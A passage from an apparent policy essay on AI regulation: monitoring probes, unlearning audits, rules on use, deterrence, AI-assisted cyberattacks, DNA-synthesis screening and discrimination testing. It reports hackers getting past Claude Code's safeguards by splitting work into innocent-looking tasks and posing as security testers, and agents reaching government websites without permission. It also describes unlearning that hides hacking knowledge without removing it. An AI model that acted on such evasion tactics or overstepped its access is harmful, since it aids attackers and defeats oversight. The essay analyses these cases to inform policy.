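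The gaps fell below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in every case. The researchers had found the direction using other clues in a separate set of invented texts, but the edit still worked when the only clue to race was membership of a particular college's alumni network. This is an advantage over removing names, because an employer can't delete every clue to race from a résumé.

The edit lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The actual damage may be greater, since the test is multiple choice, and Harabor and colleagues found that such tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. The study covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so an employer that rents a closed model would need the developer's help.

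### Duties a law could impose

Researchers validate all of these methods by looking at what models produce. Alfano and colleagues trained and tested their probe with labels from a language model that had read the conversations. Karvonen and Marks checked their method by counting models' interview decisions. Internal evidence is still useful, just as a blood test is useful even though doctors validated it by seeing who later became ill. But a rule on internals can't replace tests of outputs, because without those tests nobody would know whether the internal signal meant anything.

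The easiest duty to imagine is using a probe to monitor a model's internal signals for misuse. A regulator could keep a secret set of harmful and harmless conversations, run them through the developer's system and record how many the probe missed and how many it wrongly flagged. It would also check that the probe ran on all traffic and that someone acted on the alarms. It would need separate results for each kind of attack, because a good average could hide a failure like the 99% miss rate on long prompts. Fine-tuning can change how a model represents a concept, so the developer would have to repeat the test after each update. The duty would achieve little for open-weight models, whose users can leave the probe out. Alfano and colleagues also don't know whether their probe would work on a model that was trying to evade it.

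A law might instead require developers to disclose what their interpretability research finds, such as signs that a model recognises tests. A regulator would compare the published account with the developer's internal records, looking especially for omissions. Mandatory disclosure could discourage developers from looking for problems, as Ramakrishnan warned liability could, so the law could also require a minimum set of investigations. Some findings should go to the regulator in confidence, because a precise account of where a model represents refusal would help people who want to stop it refusing. A disclosed explanation may also sound reasonable but be wrong.

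A duty to keep evidence for investigators needs the least new science. After an agent breaks into someone's computer, investigators want to know what it was trying to do, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has done a lot of this work recently. Recording every activation would be impractical, because even a small model like Qwen3-8B would produce about 177 gigabytes in a session of 200,000 tokens, at two bytes per neuron value. The developer could instead keep the exact weights, the software settings and the full text of the session, including what the agent's tools returned. Investigators could then recompute the activations by running the text through the model again. A regulator would test compliance by picking old sessions at random and asking the developer to replay them.

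This duty could fail if the developer deletes a model version too early, or if tiny numerical differences between machines change the result. Keeping so many conversations would also threaten users' privacy, so the law might limit the duty to agents with access to outside systems, or to sessions that have triggered an alarm. Someone other than the developer should be able to examine the evidence. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could do this, since they would have access to unredacted records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's similar voluntary plan, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk teams.

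The most ambitious rule would require developers to show that a model no longer has a dangerous capability. Developers can try to remove one through "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget a subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines public models that had supposedly unlearned hacking, and concludes that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge without removing it.

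新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press article on the research, reports that some of the models scored close to 25% on a four-choice test, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, without the letters A to D. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions whose answers they had known before unlearning. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

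The unlearning had worked in two main ways. In some models, text about computer security set off a disturbance that scrambled later computation. For two of the unlearning methods, cancelling this disturbance along a single direction raised how often the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Other models seemed to work out the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the end.

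A regulator checking whether knowledge has been removed from a model would therefore have to do much more than ask it questions. It could vary the format of the questions, compare probabilities and search for neurons that suppress the answer. It could also retrain the model on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. 新智元 reports that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used this last method on unlearned models in 2024 and recovered 88% of the models' original accuracy. As with tests of outputs, a model could pass every check and still have the knowledge.

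Hidden knowledge matters less in a closed model because users can't edit its neurons, so the law could reasonably accept good suppression. The law should require more for an open-weight model, which favours filtering the training data over unlearning.

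## Rules on the people who use AI

The law could punish people who misuse AI models, as it does with most tools, instead of requiring filtered data, refusals or probes to change what the models can or will do. Salib rejects this approach because he expects bad actors to become harder to police as capable models spread. Many American officials, investors and think tanks disagree with him, and criminal law already covers the worst misuses.

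### The case for regulating use

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a16z, which invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules on them, argues that anyone who breaks the law should be held liable whatever technology they used. It compares AI to a hammer, since killing someone with a hammer is murder even without laws on how hammers are made. It also argues that rules about the mathematics of training would burden small companies without making any fraudster more liable.

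The argument for regulating users is strongest when a tool is dual-use, because only the user is certain to know what it is being used for. Users can also avoid many harms easily, for instance by checking facts or by not relying on AI where a mistake would be serious. Tort lawyers call the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider". Curl and Rozenshtein argue on this basis that users should be liable when their own choices cause the harm.

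Developers have much less control over how a model is used than its users do. In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Howell (2024) imagines a law that makes a carmaker liable when a suicide bomber drives one of its cars into a market. To sell cars under that law, the maker would have to control every one of them after the sale. She thinks laws like SB 1047 put AI developers in that position, particularly those who publish their models for others to adapt. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), says that the creator of a model can't ensure that nobody misuses it, any more than the creator of a word processor could. He would regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

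Rules on use also still apply after a developer publishes a model's weights, since using a private copy to commit fraud is still illegal. These rules leave all of the model's capabilities available to lawful users, including security testers whose requests a filter would have refused.

The Trump administration adopted much of this reasoning in March 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, and from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The Cato Institute welcomed this as a reminder that existing law has no exception for AI, and noted that state attorneys general, including those of New Jersey and California, already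 consider their fraud and discrimination laws broad enough to penalise bad actors.

The hammer is a poor comparison for the most capable models, though. Murder with dynamite is already a crime, but federal law also requires a licence to make explosives and a licence or permit to buy them, because one misuse can kill many people. Howard is right that no developer can guarantee that a model won't be misused, but the law can still impose lesser duties.

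Even the White House framework does not rely only on regulating use. It would require AI services that children are likely to use to have features that reduce the risk of self-harm, which is a rule about the product. It also calls for national security agencies to understand what frontier models can do and to plan for the dangers. Three months later, the administration made Anthropic withdraw two models before anyone had accused a user of a crime.

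Another objection to rules on use is that they can cover far more people than rules on models do. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes this objection from another writer and endorses it. A rule on the largest developers binds perhaps a dozen companies, while a rule on every risky use of AI could bind hospitals, schools, landlords and anyone who hires staff. This matters less when the rule is an old criminal law, which already applies to everyone.

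### What American law already forbids

The main federal offences don't mention AI, and most of them apply well before anyone gets hurt:

| Offence | What it covers | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Developing, making, acquiring or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempting to | Life |
| Unjustified possession | Having a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | 10 years |
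| Use of a weapon of mass destruction | Using one, or attempting, threatening or conspiring to | Death, if someone dies |
| Computer crime | Breaking into computers, or damaging them through malicious code | Life, if the offender damages a computer and knowingly or recklessly causes a death |
| Teaching weapon-making | Teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, intending a violent federal crime or knowing that the learner intends one | 20 years |

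Curl and Rozenshtein call liability for users inherently retroactive. That is true of lawsuits, but the police can arrest someone for possessing a pathogen as a weapon before they release it, although finding out in time is difficult.

The teaching offence comes closest to a rule on outputs, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot. A human chemist who explains nerve agents to a self-declared terrorist commits a crime because he knows who he is teaching. A model isn't a person who can commit the offence, and its developer normally knows nothing about the individual user. The learner doesn't break this law either. He may be guilty of an attempt once he takes a substantial step, such as buying ingredients, but reading an answer would rarely be enough. A rule on outputs would therefore apply to conduct that criminal law mostly doesn't cover.

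AI also makes it harder for the police to discover plots through informers. Someone who gets technical help from a model instead of an accomplice has one fewer person who might report them. They also don't commit conspiracy with the model, because conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. A developer that monitors accounts can partly replace the informer, but only if the attacker uses its service.

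### What a culprit expects to lose

Criminal and civil penalties prevent harm mainly by making people expect to lose more than they gain from causing it. Suppose a culprit has $100,000 in assets, faces a 10% chance of getting caught and can do $1 billion of harm. His expected payment is $10,000. For his expected payment to equal the harm, a court would have to collect $10 billion from him if he were caught. It can collect only $100,000, so a larger fine achieves nothing. Even if he were certain to be caught, he would pay only one ten-thousandth of the harm.

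Prison adds a penalty for people who can't pay. If the same culprit would dread 20 years in prison as much as losing $5 million, a 10% chance of that sentence adds $500,000 to his expected cost, so a crime that would earn him $200,000 is no longer worth the risk. Prison also stops convicted criminals from offending again while they are inside, and it can deter people who never do this arithmetic but know that hacking can ruin their lives.

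Longer prison sentences soon add little deterrence, however. Imagine someone who cares about each further year in prison 10% less than the year before. A 10-year sentence then feels like about 6.5 years, and a 20-year sentence like about 8.8. Doubling the sentence increases the deterrent by 35%, while doubling the chance of capture doubles it. This may be one reason why certain punishment deters far more than severe punishment, as Curl and Rozenshtein report. They conclude that governments may gain more from better detection than from higher penalties.

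The law also can't keep raising the penalty as the harm grows. Someone who already faces life imprisonment for one murder has little more to fear for killing a thousand people.

### Catching the offender

Cheap AI could lower criminals' chance of being caught by increasing the number of crimes faster than police forces can grow. If investigators can solve 1,000 serious intrusions a year and criminals commit 10,000, each intrusion has a 10% chance of leading to an arrest. If criminals commit 40,000, the chance falls to 2.5%. Salib cites a 2024 experiment in which an assistant built on GPT-4 exploited 11 of 15 vulnerabilities in test websites without human guidance, at an average cost of about $10 per website. Criminals also wouldn't have to pay such an assistant a share of the proceeds.

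Investigators can use AI too, and the law still works against many offenders. In February 2025, Japanese police arrested three teenagers suspected of breaking into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company, using a program they had developed with ChatGPT. The suspects were amateurs who lived in the same country as the police investigating them.

More careful offenders can stay hidden for a long time. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five Americans. The FBI took almost seven years to prepare a case against an Army scientist, who killed himself before prosecutors charged him. Curl and Rozenshtein mention anonymous accounts and foreign servers as further obstacles. Even when investigators identify a suspect, prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

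In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a more capable offender had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The agent looked for weak points, helped to break in, chose which data to take and wrote the ransom notes, with some demands above $500,000. Anthropic closed the criminal's accounts, but the person could still switch to another tool.

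The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, describes a case that Google disclosed in September 2026. An intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of login details in under six hours. The police are unlikely to intervene in a crime that fast before it is over, so stopping it depends on the victim's own defences.

### Foreign states and people who expect to die

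A court can punish only people the police can bring before it. American law covers many crimes that foreigners commit against Americans, and an indictment can stop a hacker from travelling to countries that would extradite them. It has much less effect on a hacker who stays at home, protected by the government they work for.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The agent sometimes reported login details that didn't work. The hackers got round its safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing a client's defences. They had little reason to fear imprisonment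 in the United States.

A person who expects to die also has no reason to fear a penalty. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, just before the explosives and fuel in it blew up. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said that the answers contained information already available online, so the model probably helped him little. The case still shows that people whom no penalty could deter do consult chatbots.

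Deterrence also fails to stop some offenders, and how much that matters depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people are willing and able to commit a crime, and the threat of prison stops 99% of them. If the crime is a $1,000 fraud, the other ten do $10,000 of damage and the victims can sue. But if the crime is releasing a pandemic virus, just one of the ten is enough to cause mass deaths, and courts can't compensate the people who die. Salib's worry about regulating bad actors is therefore much more persuasive for mass-casualty weapons than for crime in general.

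Some harms involve no bad actor whom the law could deter. When OpenAI's agents reached government websites without permission in September 2026, no customer had directed them to do so. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as organisations, rather than particular models or their uses. Such a law could require a company to control its own agents, whereas a law that applies only when a customer misuses an agent would not cover a case like this.

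### AI's part in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the known steps used old techniques, which is a reason not to treat the theft as an AI crime.

According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned who did what on the team. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, on a recruitment platform. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that he went through several rounds of interviews with an invented company, including a video call with its supposed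 chief executive. He then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

The hackers' first reported use of AI was on 20 October, when they used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's login details to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and went on stealing other currencies for almost four hours.

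The AI tool therefore helped the hackers move from one employee's computer to two more important ones. Binance doesn't attribute the fake job, the malware or the transfers to it. Security executive Ori Segal, interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considers the tool's role the only new part of the attack. A few days after the theft, Segal thought the hackers had probably used AI of their own elsewhere in the attack, but he had no confirmation.

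A rule on outputs might have done little here, because the tool was built to serve Binance's engineers and the requests came from an engineer's computer. 이 points out that confirming who has logged in doesn't establish that they are doing legitimate work. He advises companies that install AI tools to give each one only the permissions its task needs, to separate the right to view something from the right to change it, and to make sure they can cut the tool off at once.

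The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies involvement and is unlikely to hand anyone over. The authorities have had more success with the money. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports that the FBI published the thieves' addresses and asked exchanges to block transactions connected with them. The thieves also moved quickly. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, describes thousands of seemingly automated transactions meant to hide where the money came from.

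By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen. The Associated Press's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then got a court's permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. A judge normally decides afterwards who has a legitimate claim to the money. On 23 November, the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced the next step, an action to forfeit over $1.1 billion.

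So authorities may recover much of the stolen money even when they cannot catch the offenders, and recovering it makes further theft less attractive. This works only when the harm is a transfer of money that investigators can trace. Authorities have no comparable remedy for a stolen trade secret or a released virus.

### Banks, employers and other identifiable users

Many people and organisations that use AI do not want to hide. A bank that uses it to score loan applications has a licence, an address, records and assets, and it intends to stay in business. Suppose a regulator detects one in ten of a bank's violations, each of which does $1 million of harm. A $10 million penalty for each detected violation makes the expected cost to the bank equal to the harm. A large bank can pay that, whereas the culprit with $100,000 could not pay the penalty set by the same formula.

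Regulators also know these users already. Curl and Rozenshtein list federal agencies for consumer protection, employment discrimination, medicines and road safety that can apply their existing powers to AI. An employer that unlawfully rejects applicants is still liable if software recommended the rejections. 이 makes a similar point about Korean privacy law, which requires a company to protect personal data even if it bought its AI from a famous technology firm.

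Governments can impose specific duties on users before anything goes wrong. They can require a loan officer to approve important decisions, staff to complete training, or a hospital to log its requests to the AI and the answers it gets. Logs are especially useful because they let investigators reconstruct a decision months later. Human approval is less dependable, since an officer with 200 recommendations to check in a day may approve them all without reviewing them.

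Dividing the work among specialist agencies has drawbacks. A health chatbot that answers questions about both insurance and treatment may face two sets of rules, and an unusual product may not be covered by any agency. Agencies can also grow too close to the industries they supervise. Vague duties may deter honest users, such as a small business that gives up useful software because it can't afford a lawsuit. But these problems are common in regulation and much easier to deal with than an anonymous attacker abroad.

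Most deployers also can't see what happened in training. If a hospital buys a model with a hidden weakness, punishing the hospital won't fix the model, but it may lead the hospital to demand better evidence from the developer. So a rule on use can put pressure on developers through their customers, if the customers know what to ask for.

### Verified access to stronger abilities

A developer can try to prevent misuse by giving riskier abilities only to people who prove who they are and why they need them. Typically, a user submits identity documents and evidence of a job or project, the developer approves certain kinds of work, and the model then refuses fewer of the user's requests. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders most of the help that its normal safeguards block.

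Identity verification turns away people who can't produce a convincing identity. It also raises the chance of catching those who can, because the developer can connect an attack with a name. If a higher chance of being caught deters misuse, this second effect may be as valuable as the first.

American law has long restricted who can work with dangerous pathogens. Anyone working with an agent on the federal list must be registered through their institution and undergo an FBI background check. AI developers largely set their own rules for access to their models. Congress has not passed a general law requiring them to verify who uses the models' biology or hacking abilities. The White House framework recommends age checks on services that children are likely to use, but that is a separate issue. Curl and Rozenshtein see know-your-customer duties as a way for deployers to exclude bad actors while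 still serving legitimate users.

No public study measures how many attackers verification stops, but a hypothetical example illustrates the likely effect. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to attackers, and it limits its model's strongest capabilities to verified users. It approves 20,000 real professionals and wrongly approves ten attackers, or 1%. The number of attackers who can use those capabilities falls by 99%. But attackers make up about one in 2,000 approved accounts, compared with one in 10,000 of all accounts, because most honest users never applied. A developer should therefore monitor approved accounts more closely, even after verifying their owners.

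Recent cases show how attackers could get approved. The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 claimed to be security testers. The Binance thieves took over the computers of real employees, and a thief who did that to an approved security worker could use that worker's approval. A video interview is also weaker proof of identity than it used to be. The FBI blames North Korea for FaceStealer, a separate scheme that combined hijacked messaging accounts with deepfake videos. It took $400 million in 18 months, according to the Associated Press.

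Identity checks can establish that someone is a microbiologist, but even better checks can't establish that they will remain well-intentioned. If the FBI was right about the anthrax case, the culprit was an expert with authorised access to the pathogen.

It also excludes some honest people. A university or a large security firm can vouch for its staff, while an independent researcher or a student in a poor country may have nobody to vouch for them. It works only where a developer controls access, so it has no effect on models that people can download.

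### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA as well as instructions. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which make it to match the sequence the customer sends. A company that screens orders compares the sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If software finds a close match, an expert reviews it, and the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. The company can then refuse or report the order.

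This works whether the attacker got the sequence from a chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook, so it doesn't matter that nobody can recall published weights. Wang and Barocas recommend this kind of approach. They argue that regulation should cover the whole chain of risk for a use and strengthen existing constraints on harm, instead of concentrating on AI systems alone. The approach also places little burden on honest users, since most orders have nothing to do with dangerous organisms.

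American policy has relied more on conditions attached to federal funding than on legal duties. A 2024 federal framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. It initially covered sequences of at least 200 DNA "letters", and the minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 again said that suppliers to federally funded institutions should screen. In March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein still described identity checks on buyers of sensitive goods as partial and voluntary.

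A buyer without federal money could therefore look for a company that doesn't screen, and the evidence suggests this wouldn't have been hard. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The FBI knew about the test, and a fragment can't infect anyone. But somebody with the right skills could join fragments from several suppliers, none of which would have seen the whole order.

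AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Microsoft researchers used protein design software to rewrite known toxins and other dangerous proteins. The new versions had different sequences, but computer predictions suggested that many would still work. Some screening tools missed a large share of them. After their makers improved them, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so it's uncertain how many would be dangerous.

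A disguise that fools a screening tool once will probably fool it again, so an attacker who needs ten fragments has a better chance of getting them all than independent odds would give. If each fragment had an independent 3% chance of passing the screening, the chance of getting all ten would be about one in 1.7 quadrillion. The attacker can also go to a supplier that doesn't screen at all. A legal duty on every supplier to screen orders would deal with that problem. Dealing with repeated disguises requires regular tests with disguised orders and some way for suppliers to compare suspicious requests without revealing their customers' research.

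Even under a national duty, an attacker could order from abroad, use a desktop machine that prints short pieces of DNA, or get a natural sample of a pathogen. Each route takes time, money or skill, and few novices in the laboratory trial could complete the later steps even when they had the materials. Hackers don't have to go through an equivalent supplier, so once they have a capable model and a computer, the next place to stop them is usually the network they want to enter.

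## Discrimination and the choice between testing inputs and testing results

A regulator can easily find and penalize a bank or an employer, but first it has to show that the firm discriminated. That is hard when software makes or shapes the decisions. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and can't tell whether the software treats similar people better.

"Discriminatory output" can mean two things. A chatbot might write something bigoted, such as an insult to a religious group, or a model that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat might favour one group over another. Anyone who reads the insult can recognise the harm, but the bias in a hiring tool like Amazon's shows only when the results for many applicants are compared. A filter that blocks every slur would not stop such a tool from ranking women too low.

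In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues explain that American discrimination law mostly concerns decisions about who gets an opportunity, in areas such as employment, credit and housing. The law applies readily to a language model that chooses which applicants to interview, but is much harder to apply to a model that writes abuse about women, or that draws few women when asked for pictures of doctors.

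### What the four-fifths test measures

Suppose an employer's software considers 100 men and 100 women, and selects 60 men and 40 women. The women's selection rate is 0.67 of the men's (40 divided by 60). Under guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this software fails the four-fifths test.

Luck is an unlikely explanation here. If every applicant had a 50% chance of success, a gap of 20 or more would arise only about 0.6% of the time. If six of ten men and four of ten women succeed, the ratio is the same, but luck alone would produce a gap of two or more about half the time.

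Passing the test can be just as misleading as failing it. An employer that selects 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women passes with a selection-rate ratio of 0.83, though chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 1,000 people. A bank that approves 96% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants passes with an approval-rate ratio of 0.94, although it rejects Black applicants two and a half times as often.

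The ratio also doesn't show why the gap exists. Perhaps the job requires a driving licence, which 60 of the men and 40 of the women hold, and the software selected exactly those people. Equal rates can also hide discrimination. If 70 women and 50 men are qualified and the employer takes 50 of each, 20 qualified women are rejected but no qualified men are.

American law therefore treats a gap as the start of an inquiry. It distinguishes disparate treatment, or deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, or using a neutral-looking rule that produces an unjustified gap, whether or not anyone intended it. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2021) describe how courts handle disparate impact claims under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. The claimant must first show that a particular practice disproportionately affects a protected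 group. The employer must then show that the practice is consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refused to use an equally valid practice that discriminated less. An employer could defend the licence requirement if the job involved driving, but probably not if it involved answering phones.

### Gillis's case against controlling inputs

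Many firms try to avoid this inquiry by controlling what their software may consider. When a man received a credit limit 20 times his wife's, Goldman Sachs replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Lawyers call the facts about each applicant, such as income or postcode, "inputs". The term is narrower here than in debates where it covers chips and training data, though lenders do train their models on such facts.

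In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the law professor Talia Gillis argues that such assurances mean little. She built a hypothetical lender from real mortgage applications in the Boston area. The data contain more than 40 facts about each loan and borrower but don't record who defaulted, so she simulated defaults from past loan decisions and public statistics. She trained a machine-learning program on 2,000 loans to predict default, then applied it to 2,000 other borrowers. The hypothetical lender charges higher interest rates to borrowers with a higher predicted risk. The results show how such a system can behave, but they don't measure how much real lenders discriminate.

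Leaving out a protected characteristic didn't hide it, because Gillis could predict it from the remaining facts. Her model scored 0.84 at predicting whether a borrower was older than the area's median age, and 0.9 at predicting marital status. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. She expects lenders with richer data, such as shopping histories, to predict these characteristics even more accurately.

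Leaving out race can also widen the gap between groups. Gillis gives the example of college attendance, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that half of white borrowers and half of minority borrowers are able and have a 2% risk of default, while everyone else has a 10% risk. The average is 6% in both groups. The lender can't observe ability, so it uses college attendance. All the able white borrowers went to college, but because colleges discriminated, only half of the able minority borrowers did. A model trained mostly on white borrowers, without race as an input, will assign a 10% risk to everyone who didn't attend. It will predict an average risk of 6% for white borrowers and 8% for minority borrowers. A model that includes race could weight college attendance differently for each group and predict 6% for both, though Gillis admits that using race this way may be illegal.

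A stricter rule would also ban proxies, meaning facts that stand in for the protected characteristic. Gillis removed race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it from a model's inputs. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and non-white borrowers shrank but didn't disappear. It shrank partly because the model had less information to tell any borrowers apart.

Removing variables one at a time doesn't work well because a model can combine harmless-looking ones. Imagine that half of men and half of women shop at night, and half of each use an Android phone. Neither fact alone helps predict a person's sex. But if the men who shop at night are exactly the men with Android phones, and the women who shop at night are exactly the women without them, the two facts together identify everyone's sex.

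Ordinary mortgage variables may identify Black borrowers better than postcodes, the best-known proxy. Gillis concludes that they do, although her text gives postcodes the higher score, 0.86 against 0.79. She probably swapped the scores by mistake, since she also describes the curve for the mortgage variables as higher almost throughout.

A regulator could instead approve a fixed list of inputs, such as income and credit scores. In the simulation, a short list made predictions less accurate. An approved list would also preserve the faults of its inputs. Credit scores have traditionally reflected mortgage payments but not rent, which disadvantages renters. About 11% of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had one that a standard scoring model couldn't use. Black and Hispanic people were more likely to be in either group. Upstart, a lender that uses newer data and machine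 learning, reported to the federal consumer finance regulator that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would, at average rates 16% lower. The company made this comparison itself, using a hypothetical traditional model.

A cleverer approach gives the model everyone's race during training, so that other facts don't become substitutes for it, and then enters the same race for every applicant when the model is used. *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (Gillis, 2024) tested this on American mortgage data and German credit data. The models put inconsistent weight on race or sex, which led to meaningful differences in applicants' outcomes. The method needs an accurate estimate of how race relates to default, but training a model only to predict default doesn't ensure that it produces one.

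### A test of results

Gillis proposes that the regulator test the lender's finished pricing rule. The lender chooses its inputs and algorithm. The regulator then applies the rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers, which it can keep secret from the lender, and examines the resulting prices. The regulator can run this test before the first loan because the rule is software, whereas with human loan officers it has to wait until real customers have been charged.

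She suggests asking whether the rule treats similar borrowers alike, and whether it widens or narrows the gaps that existing methods produce. For example, Black borrowers might pay 7% on average and white borrowers 6.5%, but among borrowers with the same income and debts, the rates might be 6.7% and 6.6%, leaving a gap of 0.1 percentage points to explain. The comparison with existing methods matters because a lender that uses income will rarely produce equal prices where incomes are unequal, but a new model might still produce smaller gaps than the old one.

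Gillis doesn't set a pass mark, because people disagree about what discrimination law is for. The regulator also has to decide which borrowers count as similar, which she accepts is a moral judgement that no data can settle. If it compares only borrowers with the same credit score, it will miss any unfairness in the scores themselves.

Bartlett and colleagues illustrate this problem with an algorithm from the insurer UnitedHealth that hospitals used to direct help to the sickest patients. The algorithm measured sickness by the cost of past care. Care for Black patients had cost less than care for white patients with the same illness, so Black patients received too little help. A regulator who compared patients with the same past costs could have concluded that the algorithm was fair. Researchers saw the bias when they compared patients who were equally ill.

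### Bartlett's case for testing inputs

Bartlett and colleagues propose the Input Accountability Test. The first step is to determine what the software is meant to predict and whether the law accepts that target as a business necessity. Strength can be a legitimate target for some jobs, and courts have long accepted creditworthiness for loans. The second step is to examine each input that stands in for the target.

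Their main example is *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about an employer that used height and weight to judge applicants' strength. Suppose that, among people who can lift 50 kilograms, men average 176 centimetres and women 168, and that the height predicted from strength alone is 172. The part of height that strength doesn't explain is then +4 centimetres for the average man and −4 for the average woman. Because this leftover part correlates with sex, height fails the test, and an employer that used it would turn away women who are strong enough for the job. If the leftover part had no connection with sex, height would pass, even if the employer hired more men.

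Bartlett and colleagues therefore accept some unequal results that a four-fifths test would flag. They object to adjusting an algorithm until its results look fair because the gap may come from inequality in society rather than bias in the algorithm. They think such a correction can itself break discrimination law. The summary of *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the article, warns more strongly that policies aimed at outputs may "facilitate illegitimate discrimination".

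The employer with 60 men and 40 women could close its gap by replacing ten of the selected men with ten women who scored lower. Those ten men would lose the jobs because of their sex, which is disparate treatment. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). A city threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because it feared a disparate impact claim, and the court ruled that the city had unlawfully discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted.

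Gillis partly answers this concern, because her test measures a gap without requiring a particular way to close it. A lender that fails the test could try other models and choose one that predicts default about as well with a smaller gap, without treating any borrower differently because of race. Firms are already expected to adopt such alternatives under disparate impact law. But if every accurate model produces the gap, this doesn't help, and a strict limit on results would push the lender towards the corrections that Bartlett and colleagues fear.

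She also thinks their test is far too strict. Most facts that lenders use correlate with race, so she doubts that even traditional credit variables would pass, and suspects that the test might end personalised pricing. The test also requires knowing the target. A lender usually can't observe a borrower's wealth, and it learns who defaults only for the people it lent to.

Bartlett and colleagues recognise several of these problems, including targets that nobody can observe, inputs that interact, and the meaning of "correlated" in very large datasets. In a sample of a million people, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten times its standard error, so a regulator who rejected every detectable correlation would reject almost every input. They could fairly reply to Gillis that her test needs a similar judgement about legitimate business reasons, because someone has to choose which borrowers count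 as similar. The Supreme Court also said in a 2015 housing case that a claim based on a disparity must fail if the claimant can't identify the policy that caused it, and testing each input can help to identify that policy.

The better choice depends on the software. An employer with a height rule has one input to examine, and testing it reveals both the fault and its cause. When software uses hundreds of interacting variables, clearing each one separately proves little, and testing results is more informative. A language model that reads a whole job application doesn't even have a fixed list of inputs. If a test of results finds a gap between groups, a regulator could still test inputs to investigate it.

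### Language models that pass fairness tests

Testing results is also harder with language models, because many produce text that a person then uses to make a decision. Zollo, Gillis and colleagues ran four experiments to show how a system can pass a reasonable-looking test and still treat people unfairly.

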